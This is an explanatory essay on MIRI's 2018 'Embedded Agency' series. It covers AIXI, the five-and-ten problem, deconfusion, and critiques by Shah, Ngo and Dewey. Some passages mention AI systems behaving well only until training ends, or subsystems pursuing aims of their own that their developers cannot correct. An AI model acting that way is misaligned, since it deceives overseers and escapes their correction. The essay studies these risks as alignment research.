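# "Embedded Curiosities": why MIRI studied embedded agency

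## What is "Embedded Curiosities", and what is an embedded agent?

*Embedded Curiosities* is a short essay by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They published it on 8 November 2018, on MIRI's blog and on the discussion site LessWrong, as the last part of a series called *Embedded Agency*. In most formal accounts of rational agents, the agent stands outside the world and acts on it from there. But any agent that someone builds will be part of the world it acts on, as people are, and Garrabrant and Demski argue in the series that nobody yet has a good theory of how such an agent reasons. *Embedded Curiosities* gives their reasons for working on this problem.

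MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has long worked on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, that reliably do what their makers intend. Much of its research up to 2018 was called "agent foundations", meaning theoretical work on what agents, beliefs, decisions and goals are. Soares and Fallenstein set out an earlier agenda for this work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, with separate headings for decision theory, realistic world-models, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts one hasn't worked out) and "Vingean reflection" (how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself). The 2018 series covers mostly the same problems. In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, Garrabrant described the series as a repackaging of the old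 list around one central mystery.

That opening post appeared on 29 October 2018. *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) followed two days later, and posts on the other three problem areas came out before the closing essay. The series has a hand-drawn cartoon version and a longer text version. According to the page for MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, a lightly rewritten version went onto the preprint server arXiv in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version in August 2020. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* lists the changes, most of them Demski's. He slowed down the explanation of the five-and-ten problem, the example worked through below, because the old version had "gestured at an idea" without really explaining it.

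### Alexei and Emmy

The series opens with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every game it might be and rule them out one by one. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can reach his brain. He can therefore choose well by doing a very large search, in which he imagines each sequence of button presses and picks the one that scores best.

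Emmy is a robot playing real life. Her environment contains her, and she has no function to feed inputs into. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and she will only take one, so it is hard to say what it means for her to pick an action that is "better than the others". She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete picture of it, let alone of every way it might be. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can study and rebuild herself, and parts of her can go wrong.

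Emmy is an embedded agent. Alexei is a dualistic agent, a term that comes from Descartes' division of mind from matter. Alexei is worth discussing because a good theory of agents like him exists.

### AIXI, a theory of Alexei

The theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal gold standard for general intelligence. Rohin Shah's *alignment newsletter 31*, summarising the opening post, described it as the best formalisation of the kind of agent that mainstream AI considers. In each round, the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then works out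 the expected total reward of each action, assuming that it will choose as well as possible in all later rounds, and takes the action with the highest total.

Garrabrant and Demski object to where AIXI stands in relation to its world, not to the fact that nobody could run it. They are happy with theories that need too much computation to run, as long as they explain something. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Wyeth agree with the objection in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it chooses. The LessWrong commenter dxu wrote under *Decision Theory* that a physical machine running AIXI would let its own hardware be destroyed in exchange for a tiny gain in reward, since it has no way to represent the fact that the hardware is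 itself.

AIXI is also more computationally powerful than any environment it can consider. It can learn about environments that a computer program can generate, but no program can compute AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the problem with two agents. If one AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is not among those the first agent considers. Any guarantee of good performance that assumes the agent considers the true environment then no longer applies.

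The most direct way to make AIXI treat its actions as part of the world is to have it predict its actions, observations and rewards with a single theory, as the output of one process. Wyeth and Hutter tried this and proved that such a predictor can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each action is a 0 or a 1, the same digit is returned as the reward, and there is nothing else to observe. The proof relies on an adversary choosing the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. A technical correction to the probabilities also lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment. The result therefore doesn't prove that the approach is hopeless, but it shows that even the obvious first step from Alexei towards Emmy is hard to get right.

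### The four problem areas

Garrabrant and Demski name four ways in which Emmy differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is built from parts much like the rest of the environment. Each difference suggests an area of research, though the authors warn that the four are entangled and are really one problem seen from different sides.

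- **Decision theory** asks how to act when the outcome is no longer a function of the action. The world may contain a copy of Emmy running the same code, for example, and then it is unclear whether she should decide as if she were steering one robot or two.
- **Embedded world-models** is about how to form useful beliefs about a world too big to fit in one's head. The usual method, which starts from a complete list of possible worlds and crosses some off, is unavailable to an agent that can't store even one of them.
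- **Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor or helper, or turns itself into one. The first agent decides what to build, but the second will be much the smarter of the two, and the first needs it to go on serving goals that the first may not fully understand itself.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that searches a rich enough space of programs for one that solves its problem may turn up a program with aims of its own. Evolution is the series' example: a process that selects for reproduction produced people, who want all sorts of other things.

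### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known example in the series comes from decision theory. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to write down a general way of reasoning that gets this right when the agent knows as much about itself as it does about everything else.

The standard way to value an action is to condition on it, which means supposing that the action happens and working out how likely each result then is. The probability of result B given action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If A is taking the $10 and the agent is certain that it won't do so, then P(A) and P(A and B) are both zero. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot calculate what taking the $10 would be worth. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner has this problem if it knows its own source code. Standard probability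 theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a given program will output is a logical truth, so the reasoner already knows what it is going to do.

An agent that reasons by proof does worse, because it reaches a wrong answer. Suppose an agent and a universe are two programs, each with access to the other's code, and the universe pays the agent whichever amount it takes, $5 or $10. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect this agent to take the $10.

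It doesn't, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any sentence P, if a reasonably strong proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof. It sees that 5 is greater than 0 and takes the $5.
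2. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not taken the 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, whatever comes after it. So the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

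Every step of the agent's proof is valid, but its conclusion that taking the $10 yields nothing is true only because the agent never takes the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because finding the proof already takes a long search. Garrabrant and Demski call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the wider pattern, in which an agent rejects an action for reasons it will never get to test.

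A commenter on *Decision Theory* asked why the same trick doesn't prove that the $5 is worthless. Demski replied that it would if the agent's code checked for the opposite inequality first, and the agent would then take the $10 for an equally bad reason. The order in which the program looks for proofs therefore affects which theorems are true, which people who write theorem provers don't usually expect.

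Vladimir Slepnev described a concrete case of the problem before the series, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, and credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent does whatever it would have committed to before learning its situation.) Slepnev's agent gets its proofs from a malicious searcher, but he pointed out that a designer could end up with a bad searcher by accident. Adding a long calculation to the branch of the universe that pays $10 makes the genuine proof longer, while the spurious proof stays short because it doesn't depend on that branch. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

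Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, observed that the problem comes from comparing actions. An agent that only needs a proof that its chosen action meets some fixed standard avoids the problem, because it never considers what would happen if it acted differently. But the problem returns if the agent has a fallback option and departs from it only when it can prove that something else is better. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version for agents whose beliefs come from a kind of betting market instead of proofs. A trader in that market can bet heavily that the better action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action and the market calls off the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do it again next round.

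People don't seem to make this mistake. Demski says, again in the comments, that someone who knows they will take the $10 may imagine a silly reason for taking the $5, such as being blind. This does no harm, because they take the $10 anyway. The formal agent has an equally silly belief about taking the $10, and acts on it by taking the $5.

Alexei would have no trouble with this problem. Demski says it disappears if the agent thinks only about the outside world and ignores what it knows about its own code. The question "what would happen if I took the $10?" has a plain answer when the agent is separate from its world. When the agent is part of that world, conditional probability and logical implication, two standard tools for answering the question, give 0/0 and $0 respectively. Garrabrant and Demski have this kind of failure in mind when they write in the closing essay that today's basic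 concepts "don't transfer well to the more realistic embedded framework".

An obvious objection is that no real agent is certain of its own code. A reader of *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* asked how Emmy could know her source code perfectly, or even be sure that she is a computer. If she can't, the reader argued, she has a reason to keep looking and may discover that the $10 is worth $10. This counts against the literal version of the puzzle, since the proof needs an agent that knows exactly how it works. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a little doubt often doesn't prevent the mistake. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can still make the mistake when reasoning about that 95% case. Doubt can also lead to new absurdities. They imagine an agent that is confident it always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It turns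 left because it associates turning right with being broken. If that is its only reason, its reasoning has failed, even though it was never certain of anything.

It does help if the agent occasionally takes the unlikely action at random and sees what happens. When another commenter proposed "a grain of uncertainty" as the cure, Garrabrant insisted on the difference between being uncertain and exploring, because an agent gets evidence from exploring only if it really does take the $10 some small fraction of the time. But that evidence can be about the effects of a single random action rather than those of a policy. In the series' example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not predict a single random theft, so it might not hurt the applicant's chances, but the interviewer would see a policy of stealing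 in the code and hire someone else.

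## Why does the post say embedded agency should be studied?

Garrabrant and Demski don't expect a future AI system to leave $10 on a table because of Löb's theorem. They have a less direct reason for caring about puzzles like this one, which they give in a few paragraphs of MIRI's closing essay. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The concepts that people now use to think about agency fail when the agent is part of its world.
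2. Developers who still rely on those concepts when they build powerful optimizers will be in a bad position. (An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores best by some measure.)
3. Researchers who are just trying to make AI more capable probably won't repair the concepts along the way.
4. So someone should work on the confusion directly.

"Embedded Curiosities" says little in defense of these claims. Much of the support comes from the rest of the series and from an update on MIRI's research plans published two weeks later, on 22 November 2018. Several MIRI staff wrote the update, and Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, signed it.

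### The concepts fail for embedded agents

The five earlier posts make this the best-supported part of Garrabrant and Demski's argument. If neither conditional probability nor logical implication can handle a choice between two banknotes, something is wrong with how these tools represent choice. The other posts describe similar trouble with belief and delegation. The examples are artificial, but they can still show that a concept is broken.

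Garrabrant and Demski call the separation of agent and world an approximation that is "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems get smarter". They don't explain why, but an example from Soares helps. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat top human players at chess and Go, reason about a small abstract world such as a Go board. A program like that can safely treat itself as separate from its world, as Alexei does, because the board doesn't contain the computer. A system that makes plans about the real world may have to account for the machine it runs on and the people who can switch it off. The old concepts will plausibly work badly for such a system, but nobody can work out how badly, or how soon, from puzzles about ideal reasoners.

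### Why confusion would be a bad position

Garrabrant and Demski want future developers to be able to analyse the insides of their systems and be confident about how those systems will behave, while relying less on brute-force search and trial and error. Most engineering involves a good deal of trial and error, so it is not obvious why these developers should rely on it less.

The part of the series on subsystem alignment gives an answer, which also appears in MIRI's preprint version. Suppose you want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. This is easy to check if you can read the code. But often you can't read what machine learning produces, and can only run the program and watch. Among the programs of a given length, some print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be sure that yours isn't one of them, you have to watch for longer than the longest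 such wait. That wait is a form of the Busy Beaver function, and it grows with the length of the program faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over programs doesn't help. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, but the longest wait divided by an exponential still grows faster than any computable function.

This result is about arbitrary programs, and people who test ordinary software settle for much less than certainty. Still, it shows why testing alone is a poor defence against failures that come rarely and late, such as the one the authors worry about, where a system behaves well only until training is over. It doesn't show that a theory of embedded agency is the understanding developers will lack, and someone who accepts the result could build better tools for reading code instead.

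Garrabrant and Demski deliberately leave out the arguments about whether AI requires particular conceptual insights, which they say "are pretty long". They also don't argue that advanced AI is dangerous.

Soares goes somewhat further, though his argument is also conditional. If smarter-than-human AI turns out to be as powerful and hazardous as MIRI expects, it will apply enormous forces of optimization to the world, and people have to aim larger forces more precisely. He suspects that today's ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" are too vague for this. Part of his evidence is that he would have to take care not to talk nonsense if someone pressed him to explain the two words.

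### What evolution built without understanding

Garrabrant and Demski think AI researchers are unlikely to clear up most of these confusions "by default" in the course of building better systems. They point out that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which involved no understanding of these problems.

Evolution proves that intelligence can arise without a theory of intelligence, so it is possible to build a mind before knowing what one is. This is weaker evidence about what researchers will do. Evolution could never have come up with a theory, but engineers often try to work out why the thing they have built behaves as it does, and sometimes succeed. Garrabrant and Demski may have thought the remark about evolution secondary, since they moved it into a footnote in the MIRI preprint.

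Soares also draws a warning from evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who play video games, eat ice cream and use birth control. He fears that something similar could happen with gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. Developers could get a very capable system and then find that it is pursuing something other than what they trained it for. So he sees evolution as a reason to think both that capability can come before understanding and that this would be bad. Both conclusions rest on a single case, and it is debatable how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

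Even if all this is right, it is a reason to work on the confusion directly only if that work can succeed in time. Garrabrant and Demski don't discuss this in the essay, but Soares does briefly. He expects that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been, so adding more people later won't make up for a late start. He also thinks the history of science shows that small groups regularly make this sort of progress. That view favors MIRI, which is a small group itself, but it isn't obviously wrong.

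### What Garrabrant and Demski deny

The authors are at least as keen to prevent a misreading as to make their case. In most cases, they say, they aren't trying to connect a research problem to a specific AI failure. For example, they say they don't fear that an AI will fail because it is "too Bayesian", though readers might infer this from the fact that an embedded agent can't hold the full list of possible worlds that standard Bayesian reasoning starts from. They are even firmer that they don't imagine future AI systems "being written in second-order logic", a formal language that can generalize about properties as well as things.

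MIRI's preprint broadens the denial. Demski and Garrabrant replace "too Bayesian" and write that they aren't picturing real systems that are "bad at counterfactuals" or "bad at world-modeling". In other words, an AI system might be excellent at both, and its makers might still be in trouble because they don't understand how it does them.

The words "in most cases" leave room for exceptions. Subsystem alignment seems to be one, since the discussion of it describes quite directly how a training process could go wrong. For the rest, the denial answers an easy objection, that no real AI will search for proofs about banknotes, but it also makes the case for studying the puzzles harder to test. If they predicted particular failures, people could look for those failures in real systems and learn something from whether they found them. It is much harder to check the claim that confused concepts are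 bad to have.

Garrabrant and Demski praise alignment research that aims at more direct applications, but say it has a different "type signature" from work on embedded agency. In programming, a function's type signature states what kinds of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant compared the difference to that between science and engineering. He thinks other alignment researchers mostly chain backwards, making a plan for what needs to happen, finding what is wrong with it and trying to fix that. He chains forwards, building up "a mountain of understanding" until the problem looks easier.

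He illustrated this with a story that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had told about him. The two were discussing how to get a fixed number of very simple robots, each with only a limited set of internal states, to traverse any maze if they can talk to robots nearby. Hubinger would propose a solution, look for a maze that defeated it, and repair the solution. Garrabrant just began proving whatever he could about the robots, and meant to carry on until he had proved that he had a solution. (He thought the story didn't quite capture his approach, but couldn't find a better one.)

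Garrabrant concluded from the comparison that research like his is more likely to help if powerful AI is a long way off, partly because it is meant as the start of a long process. He also thought it was more likely to stay useful after a big change in how people build AI. When a commenter asked what percentage of the alignment problem it covers, he declined to say, because he didn't want to justify his own research in a way that people might take for an official statement. He said he was trying to find out what the other large parts of the problem are.

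### Two lenses

Researchers can choose a question because an answer would help with AI risk, an approach Garrabrant and Demski call the "instrumental strategy" lens. They can also choose it because it reveals something they don't understand. Most of the series takes this second approach, the curiosity lens.

"Embedded Curiosities" objects to how the instrumental lens affects people early on, when they know little. Judging a question by its effect on AI risk requires an account of how the answer would help. Nobody has a good account in a new field, so people are tempted to rely on "whatever shaky premises we have on hand" to reach something that feels solid. They then have a reason not to re-examine those premises. People who start from their own confusion have much less need of the premises and are more likely to notice when one is false.

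"Embedded Curiosities" offers this as a psychological observation and gives no examples. Soares reports a similar effect from a different worry. Many MIRI researchers feared that their ideas might help someone build more powerful AI, and found that they flinched away from having ideas at all until they had thought through that risk. They said they could think more freely on retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These are self-reports, but they suggest that worrying about where an idea leads can make it harder to have the idea.

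"Embedded Curiosities" says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for favouring these problems. It recommends curiosity "at times", for its practical advantages. AI also influences which of the many confusing subjects MIRI chooses to study. According to the MIRI preprint, both this series and the institute's earlier agenda began by asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing.

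### Deconfusion

MIRI's staff were calling this kind of research "deconfusion". The essay doesn't use the word, but deconfusion is the main subject of the November update. Soares defines it there as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Demski notes in *Deconfusion*, a short reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, that the word can refer narrowly to a branch of alignment research or apply broadly to any subject. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without this concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

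His first example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700, he says, were just as confused. By twenty he understood, because he had learned what Georg Cantor and others had worked out since then. For Cantor, two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members. If you put eight new items at the front of an endless list, you can still pair the new list with the old one, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. But if you take the even numbers away from 1, 2, 3 and so on, infinitely many are left, while if you take away everything above 8, eight are left, so infinity minus infinity has no single answer.

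Soares could think more clearly than the mathematicians of 1700 because he could learn from work other people had already done, not because he was a better mathematician than Cantor. If deconfusion spreads in the same way, a small institute could do it for everyone who later builds AI.

Soares believes this kind of confusion has been cleared up once already, with AI risk itself. In 1998 even serious thinkers on the subject said things that now sound confused, such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later a 14-year-old could avoid those confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares adds that machine learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only after its main proponents had clarified their own ideas. He may be right that the one led to the other, but his evidence is the order of events, and AI also improved a great deal over those twenty years,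 which could explain why researchers began to take the risk seriously.

Soares uses Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell to illustrate how such work goes. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could only convey in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Maxwell read them and put the content into three lines of mathematics that other physicists could use. Soares compares MIRI's research, "at best", to Faraday's notebooks. He doesn't expect practical researchers to read it yet, and he judges a result by whether it leaves people less confused. Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, excited him because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier. The comparison is too favorable to MIRI in one respect, because Faraday had magnets and wires to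 experiment on, while in 2018 nobody had an AI system of the kind that worried Soares.

Soares thinks the alignment problem is still at the notebook stage, because nobody can yet say precisely what it is. He tries to state one piece of it. Some of the danger seems to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, which is why nobody fears that AlphaGo will take over, however much computing power it has. But it is hard to say what "reasoning about the real world" means. It can't require that the system's list of possibilities include the true one, since ancient people reasoned perfectly well without any idea that equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system has to contain a model of the whole of reality, but then one has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspects that these questions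 are themselves confused. Unlike the closing essay, this example shows a safety question that a developer might need to answer and a gap in the concepts one would use to answer it.

In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a forum post linking to the update, John Maxwell said he thought MIRI had caused some of the confusion itself. He pointed out that machine learning researchers use "optimization" to mean finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also uses it to mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and he doubted that the two have much in common. This is a fair criticism of how Soares writes, but it also supports Soares's claim that the word isn't yet adequate.

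It is also uncertain whether clearer concepts would make AI safer. Soares gives the example of interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that you always know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. His other example, probability theory, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If a theory of alignment turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing it could speed up the development of the systems it was meant to make safe. Soares couldn't tell in advance which example it would resemble, and this was one of his reasons for keeping most new results private.

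### The rocket analogy

Soares explains why anyone would work on problems so far from real AI by pointing to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, also uses the comparison to a Moon mission, and separates alignment from the problems of getting off the Earth safely and deciding where to land.

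Yudkowsky's dialogue takes place in a world where people have aeroplanes but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's physics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso thinks pilots will keep the Moon in view and steer.

Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round Earth and no air. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The five-and-ten problem is supposed to matter in the same way. Beth's colleagues also spend their time adding up very large numbers of very small arrows, which the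 reader can recognize as the beginnings of calculus, though Alfonso can't imagine a pilot ever needing to do it.

The dialogue is a good explanation of what MIRI's researchers believed, but weak evidence that they were right, because the reader already knows that orbital mechanics exists and that thinking about cannonballs was a good way to find it. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable theory of agency, or whether puzzles about banknotes lead towards it. Beth admits that even the cannonball problem may turn out not to matter.

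Yudkowsky also has to assume that Alfonso can't simply steer the rocket. Beth suspects that its fins will stop working high up, so a pilot could slightly correct a good course but couldn't turn back from a bad one. In a world with Newton's physics, a reader can check that fins are useless without air. Yudkowsky doesn't argue in the dialogue for the matching claim about AI, that developers won't be able to correct a powerful system once it has gone wrong.

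## What do critics object to, and how do defenders answer?

Most critics of this research were responding to MIRI's wider programme, not the short essay that closed the *Embedded Agency* series. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, published his doubts in 2017, and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published his in 2018, both before the essay came out. Critics often call the research "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), an older name for much the same work.

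Rohin Shah, whose newsletter followed the series post by post, gave the most direct response. In November 2018 he welcomed research led by curiosity and thought it important to look for places where people are confused. He was less sure than MIRI seemed to be that anyone could write down a clean account of intelligence, and wouldn't have been surprised if intelligence depended a good deal on its environment. He didn't hold this view very confidently, and didn't want everyone at MIRI to move to applied work.

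Shah also questioned Garrabrant and Demski's warning in the series that an agent's parts may compete with one another, because it seems to assume that each part has long-term goals. He gave his own newsletter as a counterexample. While writing it, he rarely thinks about his larger goals and just tries to make it good, yet he doesn't keep rechecking every word until the email goes out. A part with limited time, or one that sticks to normal methods, might be equally harmless. But he strongly agreed that a search for good programs could turn up one with aims of its own.

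### Four cases for the research

Does MIRI's argument need a clean theory at all? Issa Rice noticed that critics and defenders often had different arguments in mind, and tried to separate them in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (Rice, 2020). Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments into four cases:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches people something useful about safety, whatever else they should be working on.
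- Deconfusion: people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency, though they may not need a precise theory.
- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory that lets them work out roughly what any agent will do, even an opaque neural network.

"Embedded Curiosities" falls somewhere between incidental utility and deconfusion. Garrabrant and Demski write that confused developers would be in a bad position, but they don't say there would be no hope. Demski was blunter in a comment quoted by Rice and Manheim, also from 2018, calling AI safety work "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". He has also said he expects people to build agents from the ground up eventually, which is close to precise specification, but he hasn't said he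 is working towards that.

Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who makes the prediction case. The alignment researcher John Wentworth does make it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle physicists could calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can't predict much of interest that way. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, thought the prediction case too ambitious, because no general method can work out what arbitrary code will do. (This follows from Rice's theorem, which has nothing to do with Issa Rice.)

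### Is there a precise theory to find?

Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define with an equation and prove things about. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't treat this way because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. He said his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about realism about rationality. One of his main reasons for doubting that view was that intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. He said he was explaining his position more than justifying it.

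Kosoy replied that messy examples don't rule out a simple general theory. A theory of planets should be simpler than a detailed description of the Earth, and a theory of intelligence could likewise be simpler than a description of a brain. Another commenter argued that better algorithms for thinking may be messier, as they are for matrix multiplication. The simple method of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. Someone replied that this depends on how much speed is needed, since the simple method is already fast enough for many purposes.

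Demski largely agreed with Ngo but didn't think the point mattered much. He wrote that he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory, and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting this. In 2020 he added that he saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum. Nobody can write down an organism's fitness function, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution to explain why animals have so much in common. Demski thought people who study intelligence should want something similar.

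This seems a good reply on behalf of "Embedded Curiosities". Garrabrant and Demski's argument requires that today's concepts be inadequate and that better ones be possible, but the better ones could be as rough as the concept of fitness. Ngo's objection is much more damaging to the goal of precise specification and prediction. But he had some reason to think that MIRI was promising more than rough concepts. As Rice points out, MIRI's staff liked to compare their work to that of Turing, Shannon and Maxwell, who all produced precise mathematical theories.

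Ngo has since written, in a comment on the essay *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), that he now holds something very close to the realism he used to criticise. He thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't argue for this view in the comment, so his change of mind is a reason to reopen the question but doesn't settle it.

### How far is the theory from a real AI system?

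In 2020, Shah pressed Demski on what anyone could build with a theory about as rough as fitness. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be so reliable that people working on the next one can forget about it. Someone programming in Python can write "x + y" without thinking about how the machine adds numbers. A search engine ultimately runs on logic gates, but explaining one in terms of gates would be hopeless.

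Shah thought a rough theory could support one layer of work built on it, but probably not two. MIRI's would need to support two, because it would have to change how people do machine learning, and their machine learning would then have to produce a safe advanced AI. He guessed, without much confidence, that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for that.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, replied that people often build on rough theories. Management advice seems to make firms in developing countries more productive, and the founders of the United States designed a government around rough ideas about liberty. Shah accepted the examples but counted them as one layer. Filan also pointed out that a later layer can compensate for errors in an earlier one, which is why a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail.

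Demski pointed to computer security, where experts look for a safety argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system someone actually builds, and that they would be hard even to state using a theory so far removed from that system.

Unlike Ngo's point about momentum, this objection applies to the case for deconfusion, but only to part of it. In a comment on Rice's post, Shah said it was important that people had cleared up the confusion behind "we could just unplug it", since that idea is directly about the safety of advanced AI. He objected that most of MIRI's research at the time was less directly about safety. By this standard, Soares's question about what it means for a system to reason about the real world looks more important than the five-and-ten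 problem.

Shah did not oppose theory as such, and was more optimistic about a plan Kosoy described than about MIRI's research, because every part of the plan concerns the system that people will eventually build. The plan starts with a mathematical definition of alignment and ends with a practical algorithm and a proof that it is aligned. If that took too long, researchers could prove the result for an impractical algorithm and argue informally that the practical one resembles it.

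Later in the exchange, Shah said that they mainly disagreed about whether any theory of rationality could be precise enough to support many layers. He guessed that none could and thought Demski would guess otherwise, and Demski agreed that this was their disagreement. So precision matters more to Demski's case than his reply to Ngo suggests. Both doubted that the theory would be ready in time to affect real AI systems, but Demski, unlike Shah, was so pessimistic about the alternatives that he worked as though it would be. Shah also granted that his own side's strategy looks worse if developers have to get everything right before a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because they would have less chance to learn from experiments.

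### Would anyone be able to use a precise theory?

Dewey doubted that the research would help even if it succeeded. He agreed that AIXI is unsatisfying and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he couldn't find a case where a complete formal description of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Neither AIXI had, nor Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses to make predictions. He said someone might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing useful about how it works or fails.

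Dewey gave a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help to build aligned AI if people did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he accounted for that other research. One reason his estimates weren't higher was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. Open Philanthropy had collected reactions to five of MIRI's papers from seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers. The reviews suggested that the research would reduce risk less than other technical work would. Dewey knew that experts' lack of enthusiasm could be misleading, because few philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory and he thought it was good philosophy. Even at 10%, he wanted to fund some of the research, partly because others were likely to neglect it.

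Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought Bayes and Shannon were better examples of useful theory. He expected the research to help, as Rice and Manheim quote him, "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". He thought a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first advanced AI systems in general, which should help with deception, unstable goals and other problems. When Dewey asked for examples of failures that a particular topic would address, Soares said there usually wasn't a simple match. His view fits what Garrabrant and Demski wrote the following year, and it is just as hard to test.

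Dewey's evidence counts most against using the theory for precise specification and prediction, because those uses would require someone to apply the finished theory. "Embedded Curiosities" makes a more modest case, and for that case it may matter more that two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind, and it doesn't obviously improve safety.

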